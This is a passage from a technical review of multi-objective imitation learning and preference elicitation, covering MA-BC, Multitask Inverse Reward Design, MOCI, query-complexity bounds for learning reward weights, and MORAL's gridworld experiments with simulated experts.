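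Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that neighbouring policies on the front are very similar. Two policies are neighbours if, for some choice of weights, the optimal returns are exactly the line segment between the two policies' returns. Under those weights, both policies' actions are optimal in every state, so the agent can switch from one policy to the other, one state at a time, without leaving the front. This suggests that demonstrators may agree in many states but doesn't guarantee it, because two demonstrators at opposite ends of the front are usually not neighbours.

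Their algorithm, Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC), has four steps:

1. Find every state in which the recordings of two demonstrators show different actions.
2. Remove all records of those states from the pooled data, and call the remainder the common data.
3. For each demonstrator, add the common data to that demonstrator's own recordings, which still include the disputed states.
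4. Fit a separate policy to each of these combined datasets.

If the delivery robot's helper never entered the north corridor but the cleaner did, the helper's policy would learn from the cleaner how to steer around the vases there.

Let K be the number of states in which the demonstrators' policies differ and S the number in which they all agree. Let N be the total number of recorded steps and N_ℓ the number from demonstrator ℓ. The expected loss for demonstrator ℓ's policy is at most

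ε_ℓ = C_ℓ S / (e(1 − γ)²N) + K / (e(1 − γ)²N_ℓ)

where e is about 2.718. The first term covers the agreed states, for which everybody's recordings count. The second covers the disputed states, for which only the demonstrator's own recordings help. The factor (1 − γ)² makes the bound larger for long runs, which offer more chances for a mistake and leave more reward to lose after one.

C_ℓ measures how useful the other recordings are. It is the largest ratio, over the agreed states, between how often demonstrator ℓ visits a state and how often that state appears in the pooled data. If all demonstrators visit these states equally often, C_ℓ is 1. If only demonstrator ℓ visits one of the agreed states, C_ℓ is N / N_ℓ, and sharing does not improve the bound.

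The terms 1/(eN) and 1/(eN_ℓ) come from bounding the error due to states missing from the data. Suppose a state makes up a share p of the demonstrator's steps. A mistake there is possible only if all n relevant recorded steps miss the state, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The state therefore contributes at most p(1 − p)ⁿ to the error, which never exceeds 1/(en). The contribution is small for frequent states because the data rarely miss them, and for rare states because they matter little to the return.

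In an invented example with 1,000 states, two demonstrators and γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 10.

| Own steps | Other's steps | Disputed states | C_ℓ | Agreed-state term | Disputed-state term | Bound with sharing | Bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 25 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 25 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
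| 5,000 | 95,000 | 25 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 7.36 |
| 5,000 | 95,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.18 | 3.68 | 3.86 | 7.36 |

When two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, sharing can only about halve the bound. It helps a demonstrator with few recordings much more, lowering that demonstrator's bound from a nearly useless 7.36 to 0.54. About half of that benefit disappears if the two disagree in half of the states.

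Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general. They construct an environment with two demonstrators and two rewards in which any method that learns from recordings alone and returns a policy for each demonstrator has an error of at least the same two terms, up to a constant factor and a cap on the possible loss. The dependence on C_ℓ is therefore unavoidable for these methods.

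The experiments agree with the theory. In three small simulated worlds, with 100 trials each, pooled cloning never converged to the front. Separate cloning and MA-BC both converged to it, and MA-BC did so with less data.

The algorithm assumes that demonstrators agree about a state until their recordings show a disagreement, and this assumption can be wrong. With five runs from each demonstrator in Deep Sea Treasure, the time-saving policy copied other demonstrators' actions in four places where those actions led the submarine away from the nearest treasure. With 50 runs each, the time-saver's own recordings corrected three of the four. Norms that apply only in rare situations are especially prone to this error. If only the cleaner's recordings show somebody in need in a certain corridor, MA-BC trains the helper's policy to drive past that person until the helper's recordings include the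 same situation.

### What the proofs assume

The main theorem assumes that each recording is labeled with its demonstrator, that every demonstrator is Pareto-optimal, and that the set of states is finite. It also assumes that each demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, but Sheebaelhamd and colleagues make this assumption mostly for simplicity and sketch how to relax it.

They also analyse recordings that do not name the demonstrator. If one run passes through two disputed states, the same demonstrator must have taken the actions in both. An algorithm can link such pairs until each demonstrator's choices form a connected group. The extra error from failing to link them all shrinks exponentially as the data grow. But with three or more demonstrators, this version requires that no two of them take the same action in a disputed state. Adding a third demonstrator who only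 delivers parcels to the delivery world would violate this requirement, because that demonstrator and the cleaner would both drive past a person whom the helper stops for. Handling such cases in general leads to an NP-hard problem, which means no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

The proof uses Pareto optimality only in its last step. The earlier steps show that each learned policy earns nearly the same return as its demonstrator on every reward, however good or bad the demonstrator is. If the demonstrator is on the Pareto front, the policy must be close to the front. A policy that copies a demonstrator who wastes time or forgets things has no such guarantee. This is a serious limitation for norms learned from people, who are seldom optimal even by their own standards.

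When states are continuous, two recordings almost never contain exactly the same state, so Sheebaelhamd and colleagues share data between nearby states if the actions are similar. They have no proof for this version. In a simulated drone task, sharing over longer distances helped when data were scarce, but it introduced errors that more data did not remove.

### What follows for separate rewards

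These results suggest that learning one reward per demonstrator, as MORAL does, avoids the pooling failure but wastes shared data. Each reward describes one demonstrator's aims, so no single goal has to explain contradictory behaviour. In the delivery world, however, both demonstrators steer around vases, and MORAL learns this twice. The waste may be smaller than the theorems on cloning imply, because they apply to methods that learn only from recordings. MORAL also trains in the environment, where it can learn what happens in states the demonstrators never visited.

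Learning separate rewards does not guarantee a good compromise either. In the one-state example, if the designer uses the two rewards as features and allows only non-negative coefficients, the reward learned from A depends only on the first feature and the reward learned from B only on the second. With equal weights, a₃ scores 0.83 and the other actions score 0.5, so the robot finds the compromise that pooling missed. A more flexible reward, however, might give a low score to anything the demonstrator never did. Both components would then penalise a₃, and the robot would not select it under any choice of weights.

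If every weight is positive, no policy can dominate the one that maximises the weighted sum, because a dominating policy would have a higher sum. Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect this to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, a result from economics about combining people's utilities, and point out that it assumes correct reward functions. If the learned rewards are wrong, another policy may dominate the chosen one under the correct rewards.

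A learned reward can be wrong without affecting either specialist's behaviour. In an invented example of this, each reward gives one point per job of its own kind and subtracts one point per broken vase.

| Run | People helped | Tiles cleaned | Vases broken | Helper's reward | Cleaner's reward | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helps | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Only cleans | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
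| Hurries to do both | 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Maximizing either reward alone leads to a run that breaks no vases, but maximizing their sum leads to the run that breaks one. The demonstrations don't show whether one point is the right penalty, because neither specialist would choose the hurried run even if vases were worthless. A penalty of 0 or 100 would fit their choices equally well.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose Multitask Inverse Reward Design, a method that prevents this. It simulates runs from two agents, each maximising one of the two rewards, then mixes the runs in a random proportion and learns a new reward from the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a probability distribution over rewards. By the theorem described earlier, every reward in the distribution leads to behaviour between that of the two agents. For example, if neither agent breaks vases,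 an agent that follows any of the new rewards won't break them either. A second theorem guarantees that, if the true reward is also a weighted sum of the features, following any reward in the distribution earns at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two original rewards.

The guarantee rules out good compromises along with bad ones. The method would reject the hurried run even if it broke no vases, because eight people and eight tiles are more than any mixture of the two specialists achieves. This caution suits the problem Krasheninnikov and colleagues had in mind, where two sources disagree about one person's preferences and at least one is mistaken. When two demonstrators have different but legitimate norms, the method discards the main benefit of weighing them together. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the method only in a toy cooking world. They suggest using the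 distribution as a starting point for active queries but leave testing this to future work.

### Learning what demonstrators have in common

Two newer designs are meant to use the agreement between demonstrators while still allowing for their differences. *Learning From Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Multi-Objective Inverse Soft-Q Learning. It builds on inverse soft-Q learning, a single-expert method that estimates the long-run value of each action and derives both a reward and a policy from that estimate. The new version infers a reward vector for each expert, whereas MORAL learns a single component from each. It adds a penalty for differences between the vectors, which pushes them towards a common account of what is rewarding. The experts can still differ in their preferences, which are the weights they place on the components of that common vector.

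Yang and colleagues report that the method approaches the experts' own performance when every demonstration carries a label stating the expert's preferences. When labels are scarce or noisy, a second network predicts the missing preferences, and the method remains competitive with other methods. They also argue that a common reward vector lets the agent serve preferences that no demonstrator had. This depends on the experts sharing that vector. If they have different ideas of what counts as helping, the penalty would average those ideas, and no choice of weights could separate them again.

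*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* describes a method, MOCI, that looks for shared prohibitions. It assumes that several types of demonstrator have different preferences but obey the same hard constraints, which are places that nobody may enter. The recordings carry no names, and the designer supplies only the number of types. MOCI repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each run came from each type.
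2. Use inverse reinforcement learning to update each type's weights, counting each run in proportion to those probabilities.
3. Among the places that no run entered, forbid the one whose prohibition makes the recorded runs most likely, and continue until the improvement falls below a threshold.

Forbidding an unvisited place makes the recorded runs more likely because it removes alternatives that nobody took. The threshold keeps MOCI from forbidding every unvisited place.

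In the main test, ten runs came from a simulated traveller who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. MOCI recovered each traveller's favourite terrain and marked the water as forbidden. On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error of its map of forbidden cells was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of demonstrator. If each map labels every cell as either forbidden or allowed, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell on average, and 0.25 means about six.

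Telling the two types apart explains little of that lead. In a further experiment with 50 random datasets, MOCI had an error of 0.023 when it assumed two types and 0.027 when it assumed one, a small difference compared with the variation between datasets. This is expected because the candidates for prohibition are the cells that nobody entered, and sorting the runs by type does not change that set. MOCI still needs to model two types to learn their separate preferences.

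With MORAL's weighted sum, enough extra parcels can justify the delivery robot breaking a vase. A shared constraint would rule this out, because no number of parcels can justify entering a forbidden cell. The disadvantage is that a cell that no one enters in the recordings may be forbidden or merely out of the way. Even with two types, about 13% of the cells that MOCI prohibited in the further experiment were actually allowed. A constraint also cannot represent a norm that people usually follow but sometimes break for a good reason, which needs a weight instead.

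## Proofs about how many queries are needed

Once the agent has its reward components, it needs enough answers to determine their weights. A counting argument gives a rough minimum. Each comparison has two possible answers, so n answers can form at most 2ⁿ different sequences, and the agent cannot tell more than 2ⁿ candidate weightings apart. If k weights sum to 1, only k − 1 of them are free. Dividing the range of each free weight into steps of size d gives about (1/d)^(k−1) candidates, so the agent needs roughly

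n = (k − 1) × log₂(1/d)

answers. For three components and d = 0.05, that is about 9.

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, at random. Each answer then carries about 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, and the minimum number of queries rises to about 17. The one-in-ten rate is just an illustration, since human error rates depend on the task.

Both figures ignore constants. For example, three weights that sum to 1 fill only half of the square that the formula counts, which reduces the count by about one answer. The argument also assumes the agent can always find a question that splits the remaining candidates evenly, but the available trajectories may not provide one. The agent may not need such precise weights, however. Only four of the six delivery policies in the first table were best under some choice of weights, so two answers could be enough to pick one of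 them if each answer halved the candidates. Simulations have used 10 and 25 queries, which is in the same range as these counts.

### Finding the weights from noiseless answers

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, prove that a practical procedure can come close to this growth rate. They assume that the agent knows the environment completely, including every reward component, and that each component is between 0 and 1 at every step. The person has hidden non-negative weights w* and values a policy by the weighted sum of its returns. Given two policies, the person names the better one if their values differ by more than a threshold ε, and otherwise answers "indistinguishable". There is no other noise. The agent must also have the option of doing nothing, which earns zero on every component.

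The procedure has four steps:

1. For each component, compute the policy that maximises it. Ask the person to compare these k specialists, and keep the winner as a benchmark.
2. Without asking anything, add further policies until their return vectors span all the return vectors that any policy can produce. At each stage, choose the policy whose returns extend furthest in a direction that the earlier policies do not cover.
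3. For each added policy, find the ratio of its value to the benchmark's value by binary search.
4. Solve the resulting linear equations for the weights, and compute the best policy for them.

The first step ensures that the benchmark's value is large enough to measure against. The best possible policy earns no more on any component than that component's specialist, so at least one of the k specialists is worth at least 1/k of the best possible value, v*. Allowing for the threshold, the benchmark is worth at least v*/(2k) if ε is at most v*/(2k).

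The specialists alone may not be enough for the second step. Shao and colleagues give an example with three components in which the third specialist's returns are a weighted sum of the other two's, so comparing it with them would add no new equation. The new policies must also differ clearly from the earlier ones. If the second policy were the benchmark plus a barely noticeable amount of helping, the person would answer "indistinguishable" and the agent would give helping a value of zero.

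The agent needs the third step because a plain comparison shows which policy is better but not by how much. It therefore mixes the better policy with inactivity. Suppose a parcel is worth 1 to the person, helping somebody 0.6 and cleaning a tile 0.4, and ε is 0.1. Courier delivers ten parcels, so it is worth 10, while Helper is worth 6 and Cleaner 4. Courier becomes the benchmark after two comparisons. The search for Helper's ratio starts at 2k, or 6.

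| Ratio tried | Options compared | Their values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Courier; Helper on 1/6 of days | 10; 1 | Courier |
| 3 | Courier; Helper on 1/3 of days | 10; 2 | Courier |
| 1.5 | Courier; Helper on 2/3 of days | 10; 4 | Courier |
| 0.75 | Helper; Courier on 75% of days | 6; 7.5 | Courier |
| 0.375 | Helper; Courier on 37.5% of days | 6; 3.75 | Helper |
| 0.563 | Helper; Courier on 56.3% of days | 6; 5.63 | Helper |
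| 0.656 | Helper; Courier on 65.6% of days | 6; 6.56 | Courier |
| 0.609 | Helper; Courier on 60.9% of days | 6; 6.09 | Indistinguishable |

The robot does nothing on the remaining days. The same search takes nine questions for Cleaner and ends at 0.398. After 19 questions in total, the estimated weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.609 : 0.398, close to the true 1 : 0.6 : 0.4. Six of the questions only ruled out ratios above 1, which the robot could have inferred from the first two comparisons.

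The main theorem covers the general case. Let m ≤ k be the number of dimensions that the policies' return vectors span.

**Theorem.** The procedure asks O(k log(k/ε)) questions, and the value of the policy that it returns is below v* by at most

O( (√k + 1)^(m + 14/3) × ε^(1/3) )

The O means "up to a constant factor", which here includes the length of a run and the size of the true weights. (The printed proof gives an exponent of m + 16/3 instead of m + 14/3, but this does not affect the dependence on ε.) The number of questions grows in nearly the same way as in the counting argument.

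The guarantee on the policy is much weaker. With k = m = 3, the factor in front of ε^(1/3) is about 2,200, so the bound means little unless ε is extremely small. Shao and colleagues prove a second bound, O(k^(13/6) × ε^(1/3)), for a version that ignores directions in which no policy has a large return. That lowers the factor to about 11, but the designer has to set a cutoff that depends on ε. Dividing ε by eight only halves either bound, and ε describes how finely the person can discriminate, so the agent cannot reduce it by asking more questions. Both bounds are for the worst case, and in the example above the robot would choose Courier, the best policy in the table. Shao and colleagues leave open whether ε^(1/3) can be improved.

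The agent can compute the sets of policies for the procedure's second step once and reuse them for every user, because only the first and third steps involve the user and there are at most k possible benchmarks.

Using it with MORAL's learned rewards would take some adjustment, because these rewards are never positive at the theoretical optimum and idling may score far below zero if no demonstrator was ever idle. Measuring every return relative to idling would make idling score zero, but the bounds would then also require that no policy does worse than idling on any component.

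### Why the person compares policies instead of single runs

In MORAL, a person compares two recorded runs, whereas Shao and colleagues have the person compare two policies. They give the example of one policy that produces either good or bad runs at random and another that always produces mediocre ones. A person who sees one run from each will choose based on whether the first policy happened to produce a good run or a bad one, so their answer doesn't show which policy they would rather have.

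A policy is a long list of states and actions, and nobody can judge a car's safety by reading one. People can instead judge a weighted set of trajectories, which is a few runs with a probability attached to each. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with a trip to the airport. The road takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours the other 10%, while the subway always takes an hour. The road averages 54 minutes, so somebody who cares only about average time should take it despite the occasional three-hour trip.

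Carathéodory's theorem, a result in geometry, guarantees that k + 1 runs are enough to reproduce the policy's average return on all k components exactly. The algorithm finds these runs efficiently by starting with one-step runs and extending each by one step in every possible way. It then keeps only k + 1 of the results, adjusting their probabilities to preserve the average, and repeats the process until the runs have full length. A random sample of runs would be simpler but could easily miss rare events. If a car crashes once in 10,000 trips, a person who cares only about crashes would probably see none in the sample and have nothing to compare.

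This objection is a limited problem for MORAL. If people really score each run by a weighted sum, comparisons between many different runs reveal the weights, even though no single comparison shows which policy is better. Rare events are a bigger problem, because a norm that matters in one run out of 10,000 will seldom matter in either of the two practice runs being compared.

### What noise does to the number of queries

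A single wrong answer can make the binary search fail. Suppose the person mistakenly picks Helper when the robot tries a ratio of 0.75. The robot then searches only between 0.75 and 1.5 and closes in on 0.75, where the two options differ in value by 1.5, so the person never answers "indistinguishable" and the search never ends. If one answer in ten is wrong and the mistakes are independent, the robot could ask every question seven times and use the majority answer. The majority would then be right on all 19 questions about 95% of the time, but the person would have to give 133 answers.

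*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) describes a similar weakness in the dominant method for problems such as route planning. In that method, each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights, and inconsistent answers rule out all of it. The paper instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which tolerates mistakes in the answers.

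Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, give bounds for this noisier setting. They stress in their conclusion that choosing a good policy is a different problem from recovering the reward behind a person's answers. This is a reasonable idea, since many weightings can lead to the same policy. Their main theorem states that

N = O( k log(1/δ) / ε² )

comparisons are enough to approximate the Pareto front to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A second theorem states that any algorithm needs at least on the order of k/ε² comparisons. For three components and ε = 0.05, k/ε² is 1,200, before any constants.

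The printed proof of the first theorem supports a weaker bound than the one stated. It shows that k log(1/δ)/ε′² comparisons are enough to measure each candidate weighting's fit to within ε′. The resulting error in the weights is proportional to the square root of ε′, so reducing that error to ε requires ε′ to be about ε², which takes k log(1/δ)/ε⁴ comparisons. In the example, this raises the number of comparisons from 1,200 to 480,000. Finer analyses of logistic regression achieve 1/ε² for a single weight vector if the comparisons vary enough in every direction, so the stated dependence on ε is probably correct.

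The proof also does not establish everything stated in the theorem. Cherukuri and Lala want to recover a range of acceptable weights, but a single weight vector generates all the answers in their model, so the data contain no information about any others. Their proof also assumes that the returns of all trajectories are known, so the agent could work out the Pareto front without any queries and would need the answers only to find which point on it the person wants. In their conclusion, they raise the idea of choosing a policy without recovering the reward, but their algorithm estimates the weights first, and none of their theorems bounds the regret they define.

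The proof of the lower bound compares two candidate weightings. One puts all its weight on the first component, and the other tilts slightly towards the second. The agent receives randomly drawn comparisons between the first run and one of the others. The printed calculation wrongly sets the second weight to zero in both candidates. When this is corrected, only one of the k − 1 pairs is really informative, which does give the k/ε² bound for small ε. But an agent that chooses its own questions would ask about that pair every time, so the proof does not establish the factor k for active queries.

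The 1/ε² rate applies to active queries. If two weight vectors are a distance ε apart and the returns of any two runs differ by at most B, the log-odds that the vectors predict for any answer differ by at most εB. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions is then at most (εB)²/8. By the same inequalities that Cherukuri and Lala use, telling the two vectors apart with an error rate of at most one third requires at least 16 / (9ε²B²) answers, or about 710 when ε = 0.05 and B = 1.

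The counting argument gave 17 because it assumed the same error rate for every question. Under the Bradley-Terry model, questions that separate nearly equal weights are close calls, so their answers are almost random. B = 1 is realistic for MORAL because its normalisation makes one unit roughly what a demonstrator achieves in a run. If the person were ten times more consistent, the same formula would give about 7, and the noiseless count of 9 would be the tighter limit.

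The errors that are hardest to detect also do little harm. If the agent confuses two weight vectors a distance ε apart, the policy it chooses is worse by at most εB under the true weights. When B = 1, separating weights 0.2 apart takes at least 45 answers, and confusing them loses at most a fifth of what a demonstrator usually achieves. This supports the distinction Cherukuri and Lala draw, although the argument still relies on the weights.

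### Letting the person answer "incomparable"

All these methods assume that the person has an exchange rate between the components. Someone comparing a run that delivers more parcels with one that helps more people may not have one. Designers of preference-learning systems commonly discard such comparisons. In July 2026, Drago, Mussi and colleagues proposed treating them as evidence of a conflict between objectives, in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. They allow four answers: the first run is better, the second is better, the two are equally good (indifference), or the two can't be ranked because each is better on something that matters (incomparability). They cite an experiment in which people who could put off a decision chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

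The setting differs from MORAL's in two ways. The person has a vector of k utilities for each run but no weights, so a clear preference is likely only when one run is better overall without much conflict between the objectives. The agent also starts with no reward components, so although it knows how many objectives there are, it has to learn what they are from the answers.

Drago and colleagues first show that this makes learning harder in a way no choice of model can avoid. An agent usually fits a model by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the recorded answers are under the model. If this function is convex (bowl-shaped), a search that always goes downhill will find the best fit. The negative log-likelihood of the ordinary Bradley-Terry model is convex.

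A sensible model with four answers should meet three conditions. A clear preference should become the most likely answer as one run gets far ahead on every objective, indifference should be most likely when the runs are equal, and incomparability should be most likely when each run is far ahead on at least one objective. With two or more objectives, no model that meets these conditions has a negative log-likelihood that is convex in the utility differences for all four answers.

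The proof considers a line of possible differences between two runs along which one objective improves as fast as another worsens. The runs are equal at the middle of the line and in extreme conflict at both ends. Suppose that the model is convex:

1. Incomparability is the likeliest of the four answers at both ends, so its probability there is more than 1/4. Its negative logarithm therefore levels off at both ends, and a convex function that does this must be constant. Call the constant probability p.
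2. Indifference is likelier than incomparability in the middle, so p is less than 1/2.
3. If the probability of indifference levelled off above zero at either end, convexity would make it at least as high there as in the middle, and therefore higher than p. But incomparability must win at the ends, so the probability of indifference falls to zero there.
4. The two clear preferences now share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Neither can reach p, so each has more than 1 − 2p, which is above zero. By the reasoning in step 1, both are constant.
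5. Since the other three probabilities are constant, so is that of indifference. It must then be zero everywhere, including the middle, where it was supposed to be the likeliest answer. This is a contradiction.

Drago and colleagues then propose a specific model, the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If δ is the vector of utility differences between the first run and the second, the scores are

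- half the sum of the entries of δ for "first is better", and minus that amount for "second is better"
- a constant α for "indifferent"
- γ × √k × (the standard deviation of the entries of δ) + β for "incomparable"

The standard deviation is large when the objectives rank the two runs differently. The table shows an invented example with two objectives, α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Utility differences | First is better | Second is better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
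|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (3, 3) | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| (3, −3) | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |

Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a person who had to choose in the last case would pick each run about half the time. The agent would take this as evidence that the two runs are worth the same and infer an exchange rate that the person doesn't have.

If the agent finds the best fit to N randomly sampled comparisons, the error in its predicted answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The bound on this error grows with the number of features that describe a run and with k^(3/2). Because the problem is not convex, the search may stop at a fit that is only locally best. The bound then gains a term proportional to how often the person answers "incomparable", and more data does not reduce this term. Drago and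 colleagues give a procedure that finds the best fit for two objectives by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave the case of three objectives open.

Even perfect predictions of the answers would not fully reveal the objectives. Under this model, the answers determine the sum of the utilities for every run. They determine the conflict between the objectives only up to an unknown scale, and the remaining ambiguity depends on the number of objectives:

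| Objectives | What remains unknown, apart from the scale of the conflict |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Which objective is which |
| 3 or more | Which of infinitely many rotations and reflections of the objectives is correct |

The last row follows from the formula, because the model uses only the sum and the standard deviation of the differences. The differences (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and standard deviation, so they lead to the same answers. The agent therefore cannot distinguish a run that dominates the other, by winning on one objective and tying on the rest, from a run that wins on two objectives and loses on the third.

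This ambiguity limits which policies the agent can trust. It can always find the best policy for an equal mix of the objectives. With two objectives, every policy that is optimal for some weighting of the learned utilities is also optimal for some weighting of the true ones, but the agent may miss part of the true Pareto front. With three objectives, the policies it finds for weights near the equal mix are on the true front. For extreme weights, another policy might beat the one it finds on every objective, by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective. With more than three, there is no useful guarantee far from the equal mix. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four possible answers are too few to identify many objectives.

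Learning the components from demonstrators first, as MORAL does, should remove much of this ambiguity, because the agent would already know the objectives. Drago and colleagues do not analyse this case.

### Learned components, unfinished policies and non-linear preferences

Shao and colleagues and Cherukuri and Lala treat the reward components as correct, but MORAL learns them from demonstrations. Suppose the weighted returns computed from the learned components are off by up to 0.5 for some policies. Even with exactly the right weights, the agent may then choose a policy whose true weighted return is up to 1 below the best, and asking more questions does not correct this.

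The bounds also assume a better supply of comparisons than MORAL has. Shao and colleagues compute the policies they need from a known model of the environment, and the other two analyses assume that comparisons come from a fixed source. MORAL takes its pairs from a policy that is still in training, so they change as the policy responds to earlier answers. If the policy has recently delivered at most three parcels and helped at most one person per run, even perfectly consistent answers can only show whether helping one person is worth more than one, two or three parcels.

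Finally, the bounds do not cover people whose preferences fit no weights, such as the person who wants at least two people helped and after that cares only about parcels. This person prefers five parcels and two people helped to nine parcels and one person, which implies that helping one person is worth more than four parcels. But they also prefer six parcels and two people to five parcels and five people, which implies that one parcel is worth more than helping three people. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. The exact methods that Defresne and colleagues criticise would rule out all possible weights. MORAL would still produce an estimate, but its posterior would shift towards shorter weight vectors, which it uses to represent unreliable answers. It would therefore treat a consistent person as inconsistent, and further questions of the same kind would strengthen that conclusion.

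## Gridworld experiments with simulated experts

The proofs don't show whether MORAL's loop of training and asking preference questions works in practice. Peschl and colleagues tested it in 2022 in two small grid worlds, Emergency and Delivery. In both, programs supplied the demonstrations and answered the questions.

### Emergency: one task and one norm

The Emergency environment simulates the burning warehouse. The agent has 75 steps on a six-by-six grid. The norm is to save six people, and the task is to spend time at the fire extinguisher. MORAL learned the reward for the norm from 50 runs of a program that saved as many people as possible.

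A second program then answered 25 questions, spread evenly over six million steps of training. It chose the run in which the agent saved more people or, if the runs tied, the one with more time at the extinguisher. A weighted sum can reproduce this strict ranking because no run lasts longer than 75 steps, so any weights that make one person worth more than 75 steps at the extinguisher lead to the same answers.

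The agent first learned only to save people, and later also learned to spend time at the extinguisher. The answering rule probably explains this order. As long as the runs differ in the number of people saved, every answer depends on that number. Once the agent saves all six people in most runs, most pairs tie on that number, and the answers start to raise the weight on the task.

After 25 answers, the agent saved 5.76 people per run and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher, averaged over three training runs. With 10 answers it still saved people reliably but spent less time at the extinguisher, and with 5 it did little besides saving people. In principle, about four noiseless answers could locate the narrow band of good weights that Peschl found by hand, if each answer halved the remaining range. But MORAL with 25 answers took no more training than a single hand-picked weight, so the answers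 replaced a series of training runs.

Peschl also tried asking about randomly chosen pairs. In this small world, with the task reward at its original scale, random questions worked about as well as active ones. There is only one ratio to learn here, so many pairs are probably informative.

### Delivery: three objectives and 25 targets

The parcel robot's environment, Delivery, is harder. Its 16-by-16 grid contains 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases, all in random positions. The robot has 50 steps, which is too few to finish even one kind of job. The helper had learned from a reward of one point for each person helped, and the cleaner from one point for each tile cleaned. Both lost a point for each vase they broke.

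Emergency had one correct tradeoff, but here Peschl and colleagues tested whether the answers could steer the robot to many different tradeoffs. They gave each objective a target of 1, 2 or 3 and trained a separate robot for each of the 27 combinations, which cover 25 distinct ratios because 1:1:1, 2:2:2 and 3:3:3 are the same. For each robot, a program answered 25 questions by choosing the run whose mix of work was closer to the target, without considering vases.

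The robots learned clearly different behaviour. On average, they delivered about three to six parcels per run, helped about two to seven people and cleaned about two to seven tiles. Few were worse than another robot on all three counts. One robot with a target ratio of 1:2:3 helped about three people, delivered five parcels and cleaned seven tiles.

Robots that put more weight on parcels broke more vases, up to about 0.8 per run, while those that put less weight on parcels broke very few. We would expect this because the task reward does not account for vases, and only the learned rewards discourage breaking them.

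In a simpler version that appears only in the thesis, Peschl left out the task reward and combined the two learned rewards, with target ratios from 1:6 to 6:1. The robots broke almost no vases at any ratio. Peschl also compared them with robots trained directly on hand-written rewards for helping and cleaning. MORAL's robots got slightly less done but broke far fewer vases, which the hand-written rewards did not cover.

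### An expert who wants a ratio

The program that answers the questions in Delivery does not have the kind of preferences that MORAL assumes. It converts the counts of parcels, people and tiles into shares s₁, s₂ and s₃ of the total, and compares them with the target shares m₁, m₂ and m₃:

deviation = s₁ log(s₁/m₁) + s₂ log(s₂/m₂) + s₃ log(s₃/m₃)

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the program chooses the run with the lower value. If the target is an equal split, a deviation of 0.01 corresponds to shares of about 39%, 33% and 28%, and a deviation of 0.04 to about 45%, 33% and 22%. The robots with 25 answers deviated by at most about 0.04.

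The total amount of work does not affect the deviation. Suppose the target is an equal split. The robot completes two jobs of each kind in one run, and six parcels, five people and five tiles in another. The program chooses the first run because its mix matches the target exactly, although the robot completes more jobs of every kind in the second. No set of non-negative weights can explain this choice, so MORAL's preference model cannot correctly describe the program's preferences.

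It still works. Suppose every run completes six jobs and the program's target is again an equal split. It chooses the run (2, 2, 2) over each of (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4). A weighted sum can match all three answers only if each weight is lower than the average of the other two, which is impossible. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model therefore gives equal weights, which conflict least with the answers. If each component is a plain count, equal weights also match the program's target.

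The program's answers don't depend on how much the robot gets done in total, which also does little harm. The robot always maximises a weighted sum, so it tries to get as much done as it can, and the answers only affect how it divides its time. If it cleans too little by the program's criterion, the answers favour runs with more cleaning and the weight on cleaning rises.

This correction works only if some weights produce the desired mix. Peschl chose equal numbers of each job and a short time limit so that an efficient policy with the right ratio would exist for every target. In the table of invented policies at the start, no weights select the 6:3:0 mix of Errands, so a person who wanted it could answer questions indefinitely without getting it. Delivery is therefore good evidence that MORAL tolerates one particular error in its preference model when the world is designed to make the target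 reachable.

### How many questions, and which ones

Peschl and colleagues average the deviation over all the targets to compare ways of asking. For scale, a robot that ignored every answer and always split its work equally would have an average deviation of 0.066.

With 50 randomly chosen questions, the robots' average deviation was about 0.045, only modestly better than if they had ignored the answers. Training curves in the thesis show that these robots behaved much alike even when their targets differed. They had learned so little from the random questions that they still followed the prior's equal mix. With more than ten questions, active selection led to less than half the deviation of random selection.

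| Setting | Number of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, task and one norm | 5 | Mostly saves people |
| Emergency, task and one norm | 10 | Saves people reliably, with less time at the extinguisher |
| Emergency, task and one norm | 25 | Close match to the expert's preferences |
| Delivery, two norms | About 30 | The average weights stop changing much for most targets |
| Delivery, task and two norms | 10 instead of 5 | Deviation halves |
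| Delivery, task and two norms | 50 instead of 25 | Deviation falls only slightly |

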